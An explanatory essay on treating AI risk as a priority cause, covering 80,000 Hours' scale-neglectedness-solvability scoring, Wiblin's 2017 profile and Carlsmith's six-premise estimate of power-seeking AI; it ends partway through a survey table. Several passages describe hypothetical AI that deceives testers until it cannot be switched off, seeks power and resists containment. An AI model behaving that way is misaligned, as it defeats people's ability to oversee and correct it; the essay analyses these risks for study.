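# Shaping the development of artificial intelligence as a priority cause: the case, and its two levers of technical research and government strategy

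## What it means to call AI a priority cause, and where the claim came from

A priority cause, or pressing problem, is one where an extra person or dollar should do more good than on most other problems. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has argued since 2016 that the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are such a problem, and it now ranks them first among the problems it has compared. Some large donors have come to similar views. Robert Wiblin, then the charity's director of research, set out the case for general readers in 2017, in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*. He based it on three estimates: how much is at stake, how little people are doing about it, and how far extra work would help. He thought most of that help would have to come from technical research on making AI systems safe and from strategy for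 governments.

### The next person and the worst problem

Most people who rank problems in this way belong to, or borrow from, effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find out how a given amount of time or money can do the most good. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, an account of how he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours chose their causes, Benjamin Todd looks for problems that are at once big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most by working on them. The worst problem in the world may fail that test if thousands of able people already work on it, or if nobody knows what to do about it.

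Lead poisoning is a good illustration, and it comes from a grantmaker that also funds work on AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) estimates that lead kills about a million people a year, roughly as many as malaria or tuberculosis. Yet until recently philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on lead, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. Progress also looked cheap. After a 2019 study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that lead levels in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. This suggests that another million dollars would do more good if spent on lead than on malaria, though not that lead is the worse problem. The relevant measure is marginal value, the good that the next dollar or person does, which can be low even in a field where past spending has done a lot of good on average.

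Much of the work that effective altruists compare does good only if certain events happen, so they judge it by expected value. They multiply the good in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, which is higher than that of a project certain to save 50. By this reasoning, someone can sensibly spend a career trying to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen. Many people find that uncomfortable, and with AI they have some reason to, since there is no series of past cases from which to estimate the probability.

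### Four more terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Todd explains what is special about such risks by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only the people alive at the time, but far worse if we also count everyone who would have lived afterwards, because a civilisation can recover from the first.

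Longtermists and others disagree about whether to count those later people, and how heavily. Longtermism is the view that effects on future generations matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. William MacAskill, who founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, helped coin the word. Todd gives the example of broken glass left in a forest, which would hurt a child who stepped on it in a hundred years as much as one who stepped on it tomorrow. Many people accept this but doubt that the far future should outweigh the present. They can still worry about extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive.

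80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. An AGI could do scientific research, design a product and run a business, whereas a chess program is narrow however well it plays. Older texts use related terms with slightly different meanings. Wiblin cited a survey about "high-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "transformative AI", which he defined by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A fairly narrow system could in principle set off such a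 transition, so forecasts for one of these milestones do not carry over to another.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Wiblin illustrated the difficulty with the example of a drug company that gives its algorithms the goal of reducing cancer incidence. The algorithms produce a compound that prevents cancer very well for years and then kills everyone who has taken it, because people who die early do not live to develop cancer. He stressed that such a machine might well "know" what its owners had meant, but this would not change the behavior of a system built to pursue the goal as stated.

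In 2017, Wiblin wrote that a machine would do exactly and literally what people first programmed it to do, but this description is now dated. In Todd's more recent account, developers program little of a system's behavior directly. They feed data through a network of trillions of adjustable numbers, nudge the numbers to improve the output, and then watch how the finished system behaves. The danger he describes is mainly that training will instill a tendency nobody asked for, rather than that someone will word an order carelessly. Both accounts describe a gap between what people intend and what the system does, which alignment research tries to close.

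### How the claim took shape

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Todd traces the idea that AI could help improve AI, and so speed up its own progress, to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two founders of the field. In the early 2000s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, became one of the first organisations to work on the dangers. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that AI might pass from human level to far above it very quickly, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. In his best-known example, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.

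In 2015, many prominent machine-learning researchers signed an open letter calling for more research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The same year, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation, to distribute in grants. About 300 groups applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total.

In August 2015, GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, both known for hard-headed comparison, published a review of the risks from advanced AI. GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, had started the Open Philanthropy Project with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The project became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The review appeared as both GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*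 (2015) and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reviewers called it "shallow", meaning a quick look to decide what deserved a longer one. They found the arguments for catastrophe highly speculative and the timing very uncertain, but concluded that the stakes were large enough to justify preparing anyway. They also thought it premature to campaign for regulation.

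In 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute's reasoning, arguing in part that people might build AI as a passive tool that answers questions, with no goals to pursue in the world. In 2016 he announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. In his essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the 2015 review, he judged the cause by the funder's three criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability had long been his chief reservation, because the technology might be a century off and might look nothing like the AI of the day. He said he changed his mind because he had come to think there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that they could already identify technical problems worth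 solving.

According to the essay, Open Philanthropy's staff tested these opinions by asking 35 AI researchers for a conversation, seeking out likely critics in particular, and 25 agreed. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few well-known researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question, so their general goodwill is limited evidence. Karnofsky listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations. One of his closest advisers was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

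80,000 Hours published its own first profile a month before Karnofsky's announcement. The accompanying notice, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics on keeping an AI's goals in line with human intentions, and did not mention governments. When Wiblin rewrote the case a year later, he put government strategy alongside technical research.

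### Wiblin's profile of 2017

Wiblin wrote for people deciding what to do with their working lives, and he assumed no technical background. His profile was one of a series that compared problems using a common framework. He and his colleagues had spoken to Bostrom; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors; Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind; Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy at Oxford; Nate Soares, the head of MIRI; Daniel Dewey, who looked for researchers and funding opportunities in the field; and several others, including an unnamed professor of computer science. Nearly everyone on the list already worked on the problem or funded others who did, so they knew the most about it but were also the least likely to call it a distraction. The charity rated its investigation "medium-depth" and warned that gaps probably remained.

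He rated the cause "first tier", among the most pressing problems a reader could choose, and backed the rating with numerical scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability. He argued that experts thought machines with human-level ability would more likely than not arrive this century, that such machines could do catastrophic harm unless people designed them with care, and that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on how to do that. He was less consistent about the work's prospects. Near the start he wrote that people could probably overcome the technical challenge if they put in the effort, but in his summary he wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

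Wiblin discussed the critics at some length. Some thought machines of this kind were a long way off. The economist Robin Hanson expected them to overtake people eventually, but so gradually, and under the control of so many different parties, that none would gain a decisive position. Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning, doubted that Bostrom or anyone else could make meaningful predictions so far ahead. Wiblin replied that nobody needs to be certain of a fire before buying fire insurance. This is a sound answer to doubts about probability. It is a weaker answer to someone who accepts the danger but doubts the remedy, because an insurer is bound by contract to pay after a fire, and nobody in 2017 could promise that a research programme would work. Wiblin granted that someone who feared AI but expected little from more research could reasonably work on something else.

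The second half of the profile gives career advice under five headings, starting with technical research. Wiblin thought the field lacked researchers more than money, and suggested that readers consider joining it if they could complete a doctorate in computer science or a similarly quantitative subject at a top-20 university.

Strategy and policy research covered questions such as how to avoid an arms race between countries, how to respond if machines displace workers quickly, and who should choose the goals of a very powerful system. Some people would work on the answers in universities and think tanks, and others would carry them out in government, in places like the White House science office or the American military's research agencies. Wiblin warned that it is easy to do more harm than good. An adviser who tells officials that AI will give their country an edge over its rivals, and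 says too little about cooperation, may help start an arms race. Brundage wrote a companion guide to these careers, which 80,000 Hours promoted in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

The remaining three headings cover supporting work. Wiblin reckoned that about half the staff of a research organisation do things other than research, and he thought people underrated these roles. His example was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager who helped Bostrom's institute at Oxford grow from 5 staff to 16 while Bostrom wrote his book. The second heading, advocacy, meant persuading others to work on the problem or fund it. Wiblin wanted this done soberly, since sensational claims could discredit the subject. The third was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Because people were by then scarcer than money, Wiblin called this a reasonable option for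 readers whom none of the other roles suited. He suggested they join the effective altruism movement and give to a fund run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he disclosed that 80,000 Hours was part of both the movement and the Centre.

By 2020, arguments of this kind had redirected millions of dollars and many careers, according to 80,000 Hours (2020). That year the charity interviewed Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supported the field but thought its classic arguments had received too little scrutiny. The charity has replaced Wiblin's text twice. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) was much longer and concentrated on existential risks. In February 2026, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) rebuilt the argument around AI that takes over human labour and transforms society very quickly.

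### The parts of the argument

All these versions make the same basic argument. Very capable AI may arrive within the lifetime of people now living, and it could bring anything from great wealth to extinction. Few people work on steering it towards the good outcomes, so a newcomer can still find useful things to do, and there is some chance that this work will change the outcome. The estimates of stakes, neglect and the chance of making a difference are multiplied together, so if nothing anyone does today will affect the systems that eventually matter, the size of the stakes is irrelevant. Neglect is the hardest of the three to interpret, since a field can be empty because nobody has noticed it or because capable people looked and saw nothing to be done.

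The two levers address different kinds of risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), who was in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI, separated misalignment risks, in which systems do not reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which arise from how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI. Technical research addresses the first kind and government strategy the second. Wiblin thought that success with one would not make up for failure with the other, since a world that had learned to control intelligent machines could still fight a war over them.

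## How a problem is scored, and how AI scored in 2017

Ranking AI against other problems requires numbers for Wiblin's three estimates and a rule for combining them. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* provides both. Coefficient Giving devised the original method, and 80,000 Hours developed it into a formula with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

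The aim is to estimate the marginal value of a unit of resources, which can be a dollar or a year of someone's work. That is hard to estimate in one go, so the formula splits it into three fractions:

good done / extra unit = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra unit)

The first fraction is scale, or how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. The second is solvability, which 80,000 Hours measures as the share of the problem that a doubling of effort should solve. The third is neglectedness, or the proportional increase in resources from adding one unit. One more person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 people, but a 0.001% increase in a field of 100,000. When the three fractions are multiplied, "share of problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" cancel,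 which leaves good done per extra unit.

Suppose 50 people are trying to cure a disease. A cure would save a million years of healthy life, and doubling the workforce would solve a tenth of the problem. One more person increases the workforce by 2%, which should solve 0.2% of the problem and save 2,000 years of healthy life.

Splitting the formula into several terms is useful if people can judge the pieces better than the whole. It is easier to count the people working on AI safety, and to argue separately about how dangerous AI is, than to guess what one more researcher would achieve. Some critics regard the middle terms as padding, and it is true that any quantity could appear in both the numerator and denominator without changing the answer. The formula breaks down if nobody works on a problem, because adding one person is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this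 by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Adding points

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale because problems differ so much that the raw numbers are awkward to use. In its example, global health receives about $300 billion a year and factory farming less than $100 million. Two extra points on the scale mean ten times as much, and one extra point means about 3.2 times as much. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the three scores can be added together.

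| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk if people solved the whole problem | Neglectedness: direct spending a year, or full-time staff | Solvability: share of the problem that doubling direct effort would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or 1 person, or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million or 10 people | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million or 100 people | 100% |
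| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million or 1,000 people | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion or 10,000 people | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion or 100,000 people | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion or 1 million people | 0.01% |

The full rubric has other columns for scale, so that problems can be ranked together even if solving them brings different kinds of benefit. A problem also earns 14 points if solving it would save a billion years of healthy life or add $100 trillion to world output each year. 80,000 Hours calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain. A comparison between AI and engineered pandemics can use the extinction column alone, but one between AI and malaria also depends on the exchange rate.

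The extinction column has its own weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Yardsticks* (2014) says a measure of scale should track the good that people really care about and be easy to observe. It says existential risk does well on the first criterion, at least for anyone concerned with the long run, but concedes that it is hard to measure.

### AI's 27 points

Wiblin gave AI 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, for a total of 27 out of 36.

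To score scale, he estimated a 1–10% risk that machine intelligence would cause a "serious catastrophe" within 100 years. A 1% risk corresponds to 14 points and a 10% risk to 16. The score of 15 is halfway between them, which corresponds to a risk of about 3.2% because the scoring is logarithmic.

For neglectedness, he rounded annual funding up to $10 million from his 2017 figure of $9 million, which gives 8 points. His count of fewer than 100 people gives about the same score. When the funding and staff scores differ, the rule is to use the lower one, since that is where most of the resources are.

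For solvability, he thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which earns 4 points. The reduction is relative, so a risk of 3.2% would fall to about 3.17%.

These scores can be converted back into an effect per person. Solving the whole problem would cut the risk by 3.2 percentage points, and doubling the effort would achieve 1% of that, or 0.032 points. If 100 people share the credit for the doubling, each cuts the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, which is roughly one chance in 300,000 of preventing the catastrophe. An extra $100,000 a year has the same estimated effect, since it is 1% of $10 million.

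In 80,000 Hours' own conversion table, one extra person working on a problem that scores 28 reduces existential risk by 0.001%. A score of 27 is one point lower, so the effect is about 3.2 times smaller, or 0.0003%. The two calculations match, which confirms that the arithmetic is consistent but is no evidence for the inputs, because both use the same ones. The figure also depends on how long the extra person stays. The rubric measures effort per year, and a doubling of effort that lasted one year would presumably achieve less than one that lasted decades.

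The phrase "serious catastrophe" is a bigger problem. The rubric awards points for reducing the risk of extinction, or for an equivalent increase in the expected value of the future, but an AI disaster could kill millions of people without ending humanity's prospects. If one serious catastrophe in ten were existential, the scale score would fall from 15 to 13 and the total to 25. Hilton removed this mismatch in the 2022 profile by estimating the risk of existential catastrophe directly, at around 10%, which would earn the full 16 points on scale. But he also put 2020 spending at around $50 million, which would lower the neglectedness score by 1.4 points. With solvability unchanged, the new total would be 26.6, almost the same as Wiblin's.

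### Why each doubling counts the same

The formula measures effort in doublings because 80,000 Hours expects returns to be logarithmic. Each doubling of spending should solve about the same share of a problem, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the role of neglectedness from this assumption. If total impact is I × T × log(R), where I is importance, T is tractability and R is the resources spent, then the impact of the next unit of resources is I × T / R. Neglectedness is the 1/R, so all else equal, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the money.

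When 80,000 Hours converts scores into effects, it divides the gain from doubling a field equally among the newcomers. This is a slight simplification, because under logarithmic returns the first newcomer achieves more than the last. In a field of 100 people, the first would achieve about 1.4 times the average. That difference equals about a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in the other figures.

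The main argument for logarithmic returns comes from a series of essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that people achieve nothing on each problem until their spending reaches a threshold, and then solve it completely.

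Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, and nobody has reason to favour one order of magnitude over another. The range covers about ten doublings, so each has about a one-in-ten chance of containing the threshold. The tenth doubling costs some 500 times as much as the first but has the same chance of success. If people have spent $10 million without success, the threshold must be higher, and each of the remaining six or seven doublings has about a 15% chance of containing it.

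In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) then estimated the value of an extra dollar of research that might bring a solution forward as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total spent so far and k reflects how likely further work is to succeed. B, z and k correspond to scale, neglectedness and solvability, though he had not set out to reproduce them.

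He concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. If a problem might be easy but might also be extremely hard, k depends on the logarithm of how much more work it could take. Someone who thinks it could take 10,000 times the effort so far, rather than 100 times, should only halve k. But k also includes the probability that the problem has a solution and the probability that current efforts are anywhere near enough to find it, and either can be close to zero. Sceptics who think today's research will have no bearing on the AI systems that eventually matter are disputing one of these probabilities, so the logarithm does not weaken their objection.

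Wiblin's solvability score was pessimistic by Cotton-Barratt's standards. If each doubling of spending removes 1% of the risk, ten doublings, from $10 million to about $10 billion a year, remove only about a tenth of it. Cotton-Barratt's example was a problem with at least an even chance of being solved by the time people have done a thousand times as much research, which works out at about 5% per doubling. Wiblin's 1% is also hard to reconcile with his optimism about the technical challenge, unless he expected returns to improve later or thought much of the risk was not technical. But his recommendation did not depend on optimism, because so few people worked on AI safety that each newcomer could expect a relatively large share of even a small gain.

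AI safety consists of many problems, so the argument for a single threshold does not automatically apply. Cotton-Barratt argued that such fields should also show roughly logarithmic returns if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and the harder problems are not generally more valuable. If people solve the easy problems first, the next batch offers about as much benefit but takes ten times the resources. He excluded fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and alignment might turn out to be one of these.

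Cotton-Barratt found some support for logarithmic returns in American drug approvals, which continued at a roughly steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though he acknowledged that there may be other explanations. He expected the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whose work he cites, used the number of first-rate contributors as a rough measure of progress and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones.

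AI safety was a new field in 2017. Quadrupling spending halves the value of the next dollar under a square-root rule and cuts it to a quarter under a logarithmic rule. If new fields follow the square-root rule, the rubric deducts too many points as they grow.

### When returns follow another pattern

Some problems yield no benefit until people solve them completely. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and an alignment method that fails once systems become powerful enough might be little better than none. Critics have used such cases to argue that it makes no sense to measure what percentage of a problem has been solved. Cotton-Barratt's model can handle such problems because it assumes a threshold from the start. Its smooth curve describes people's expectations when they do not know where the threshold lies.

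The logarithmic rule can mislead when people know roughly how much money a problem needs. Before anyone had spent money on a COVID-19 vaccine, the problem was completely neglected. But raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for delivering doses to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have made a difference. Anyone using the rule would have overrated the first million, unless that money encouraged others to spend more.

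Other problems have returns that hardly diminish. Hauling away a large heap of rubbish costs about as much per tonne at the end as at the beginning, so how much others have already spent matters little. Returns may also diminish more slowly in a big problem than in a small one, because there is more easy work to do. For these reasons, some effective altruists would drop neglectedness as a separate factor. They think even a brief look at the available projects is better evidence than a count of the people already in the field.

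80,000 Hours defends the neglectedness factor by arguing that people usually take the best opportunities first. It adds that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons, and it thinks society greatly undervalues future generations. This defence works best as a reason to look at AI in the first place. Once someone has a specific proposal, its likely results are a better guide than the size of the field.

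The critics also point out that people differ enormously in what they can contribute. The charity's rubric accounts for this by adding up to 4 points for personal fit, equivalent to a factor of 100. For someone with no aptitude for AI work, AI would score 27, the same as a 23-point problem to which they were exceptionally well suited.

### Drawing the boundaries of a problem

A problem's score also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole, because global health includes many diseases that are harder or more expensive to fight. Someone who wanted AI to score well could compare the most promising line of safety research with all of global health.

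Broad definitions can also inflate a score. Lizka's *ITN 201* (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness) describes a "cause-stuffing pump", which relies on a rule of thumb that most problems are within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability. An advocate can add huge, neglected and nearly hopeless goals to a cause, making it 1,000 times as important, and then use the rule to deduct at most a factor of 100 for tractability. The cause now looks ten times better, though the next dollar would fund exactly the same work. In 80,000 Hours' points, it gains 6 for scale and loses 4 for solvability. A goal as broad as making the arrival of advanced AI go well could be inflated this way by accident.

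Lizka also warns against defining a problem broadly when scoring its importance and narrowly when scoring its neglectedness. Wiblin's scale score covered any serious catastrophe from machine intelligence, but his neglectedness score counted only people working directly on safety. It left out engineers who make ordinary AI products more reliable, though their work may reduce some of the same risk. 80,000 Hours deliberately excludes such indirect effort because it is hard to measure. It compensates by lowering the solvability score, assuming that others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. This works only if the person scoring solvability remembers to make the adjustment.

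A similar risk is counting the same advantage twice. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, Wiblin made this complaint in 2016 about looser versions of the framework, whose three questions have vague boundaries. If someone calls AI safety tractable because a newcomer can still find easy questions, the tractability score already reflects neglect, and adding points for neglectedness would count it again.

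Defining solvability by a doubling of resources is meant to prevent this. Doubling a tiny field costs little, but that cost is counted under neglectedness, not solvability. Wiblin's profile came close to blurring the two, since he expected rapid early progress partly because so few resources had gone into the work. However, his solvability estimate was so low that it seems unlikely he inflated it.

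### How much a gap in scores means

80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest factor to score. Analysts can use the results of past programmes for malaria or tuberculosis, but for a field that needs new ideas they usually rely on personal judgement, as Wiblin did for his 1%, ideally supported by a survey of experts.

Disagreement among experts makes the number even harder to choose. Suppose half of them think doubling the effort would remove 2% of the risk, and the other half think 0.01%. The average is about 1%, which is the right figure for an expected-value calculation, but nearly all of it comes from the optimists. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.14%, which would score 1.7 points lower. A score of 4 doesn't show whether experts broadly agree on 1% or are deeply divided.

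The formula also protects less against errors than a looser method does. In *The important/neglected/tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, Wiblin listed, as one argument for scoring several criteria, that a major error in one part of the research affects the result less. When the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. Lizka worries about "conclusion-laundering", in which an estimate restates its author's opinion in numbers without adding independent evidence. She recommends checking the result with a completely different kind of estimate, such as what a particular research group might achieve in three years.

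80,000 Hours asks readers to be very skeptical of its totals, and prefers to use them to compare problems rather than to predict what one person will achieve. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only if the scores differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100, and regards a gap of 3 points or fewer as close to a tie. AI scored 27, so on the scores alone, 80,000 Hours could be reasonably confident that AI was a better choice than another problem only if that problem scored 23 or less. Wiblin could plausibly have assumed that one serious catastrophe in ten would be existential, and that doubling the effort would remove 0.1% of the risk rather than 1%. Together, those two changes would lower AI's own score to 23.

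Some problems' scores differ by 8 points, which implies that working on one is 10,000 times more effective than working on the other. 80,000 Hours expects the true gaps to be smaller, because an exceptionally high score may contain an unnoticed mistake, and work on an apparently minor problem may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. It therefore considers other evidence alongside the scores in its profiles.

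## How likely an AI catastrophe is

When scoring the problem's scale, Wiblin assumed a 1–10% risk that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years. He argued for that range but did not calculate it. Others have since multiplied the probabilities of individual premises, surveyed thousands of researchers, and paid forecasters to try to change one another's minds. They have not agreed on an estimate. In one study, after eight weeks of discussion, the typical member of one group put the risk this century at 0.12% and the typical member of the other at 20%.

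### From a badly chosen goal to an AI workforce

Wiblin argued in 2017 that humans dominate the planet almost entirely because they are more intelligent than other animals. The fate of gorillas depends on what humans do, and if machines surpass us in intelligence, our fate may depend on what they do.

He then argued that nobody knew how to state a goal that a very capable machine could pursue to the letter without doing harm. In his cancer-drug example, the company gradually takes people out of the research because their ideas are usually worse than the algorithms'. The system predicts that its compound, a slow poison, will bring cancer rates to zero only if almost everyone takes it. It therefore combines the poison with a drug that prevents cancer, and early tests look excellent.

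Wiblin argued that people could not simply switch such a machine off, because it would appear to do what they wanted until it was certain that they could no longer stop it. The argument depends heavily on this claim, since otherwise people could correct their mistakes as they do with other technologies. The claim is also hard to test, because a deceptive system would behave like a safe one until then. To deceive people in this way, a machine would have to be able to tell whether it was in training or in real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists that ability, which researchers call situational awareness, as a separate precondition for disaster.

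80,000 Hours now starts from work instead of from a badly chosen goal. Its argument of February 2026 has five steps:

1. AI systems take over the kinds of human work that produce the most economic value.
2. Society changes as deeply as it did with farming or industry.
3. The change is very fast, especially if AI systems also do the research that improves AI.
4. It creates several grave dangers, some of them existential.
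5. People can reduce these dangers, but few are trying.

The charity uses cash machines to illustrate how AI could take over work. Cash machines did not put all bank tellers out of a job, because the tellers could move to other tasks. A machine that also ran the bank's computers, advised its customers and helped set its strategy would leave them far fewer tasks to move to.

The argument for a deep transformation comes from economic history. Ploughs and steam engines let each person produce more, which supported larger populations that had more ideas. The number of people always limited the pace of progress. AI workers would loosen that limit, because anyone with enough hardware could copy them. The charity thinks it may be feasible to run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer. If those copies also improved AI, each generation could help build the next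 one faster, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Some researchers think this could produce a century of progress in a decade.

80,000 Hours lists several things that could prevent a rapid transformation by AI. Chips, energy or data could run short, the easy discoveries could run out, or a few tasks that only humans can do could delay everything else. It thinks people should prepare even if the chance of a rapid transformation is only 10%. But it concedes that a slow transformation would probably mean lower risks, and that uncertainty about the speed makes it harder to compare AI with causes such as factory farming.

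The list of dangers has also grown. Wiblin mentioned war and unemployment, but he was mainly worried about a machine with the wrong goal. The 2026 article adds that a small group with a vast AI workforce could seize power, because it would no longer need so many other people to cooperate. It also warns that AI could help people make biological weapons, that AI systems might have welfare that matters, and that all this could lead to a war between great powers. Some of these dangers don't depend on the five steps. For example, a system that was good only at biology could still help somebody design a pathogen.

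A longer list of dangers makes it more likely that at least one is real, so the case is harder to dismiss than it was in 2017. But it also makes a single figure for "AI risk" less useful to anyone choosing what to work on. For example, a method that made AI systems obey their developers perfectly would not stop developers who wanted to seize power, and might even help them.

### A probability built from six premises

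In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk from misalignment alone. He found the comparison with other species suggestive but inconclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and people can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees could not influence how humans evolved.

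His own argument is that an AI system that plans ahead has a reason to seek power even if nobody told it to, because money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. That would make a failure of AI unlike an accident at a nuclear plant. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but an AI system could also actively resist efforts to contain it.

Carlsmith considered what he called APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

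| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
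| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The first two columns are Carlsmith's, and the others are calculated from his numbers. Even if one premise were certain, the result would not rise above 13%, but any one premise can bring it close to zero. Small changes in the same direction add up quickly. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would give 12%, and lowering each by ten points would give 1.8%.

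Carlsmith was least sure about alignment. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many faults before release. A system could pass the tests by deceiving people, but only if its goals gave it a reason to seek release and nobody detected the deception.

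He was also unsure whether a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but far from the end of human control. He expected that after serious failures companies would recall products and governments would pass laws or sign agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. These responses might not be enough if AI improved very quickly, if safe systems cost much more or worked less well than risky ones, or if some systems behaved well for years before acting against people.

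When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing a new breakdown in the report. Someone who now thought that APS systems were 95% likely to be feasible and that an incentive to build them was also 95% likely, but kept his other estimates, would get 8.9%.

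The method has known biases. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower estimate. They may also fail to imagine fully what it would mean for the earlier premises to be true. For example, if AI systems seeking power have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have already failed. Carlsmith noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. His version with three premises also gave about 5%, but this is only a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also warned that most of the people he discussed these questions with were already worried about AI.

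### What AI researchers estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and 15% of those invited took part. People often quote its median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Fewer than half of the participants answered that question, because the organisers put three versions of it to different random groups.

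| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | People answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

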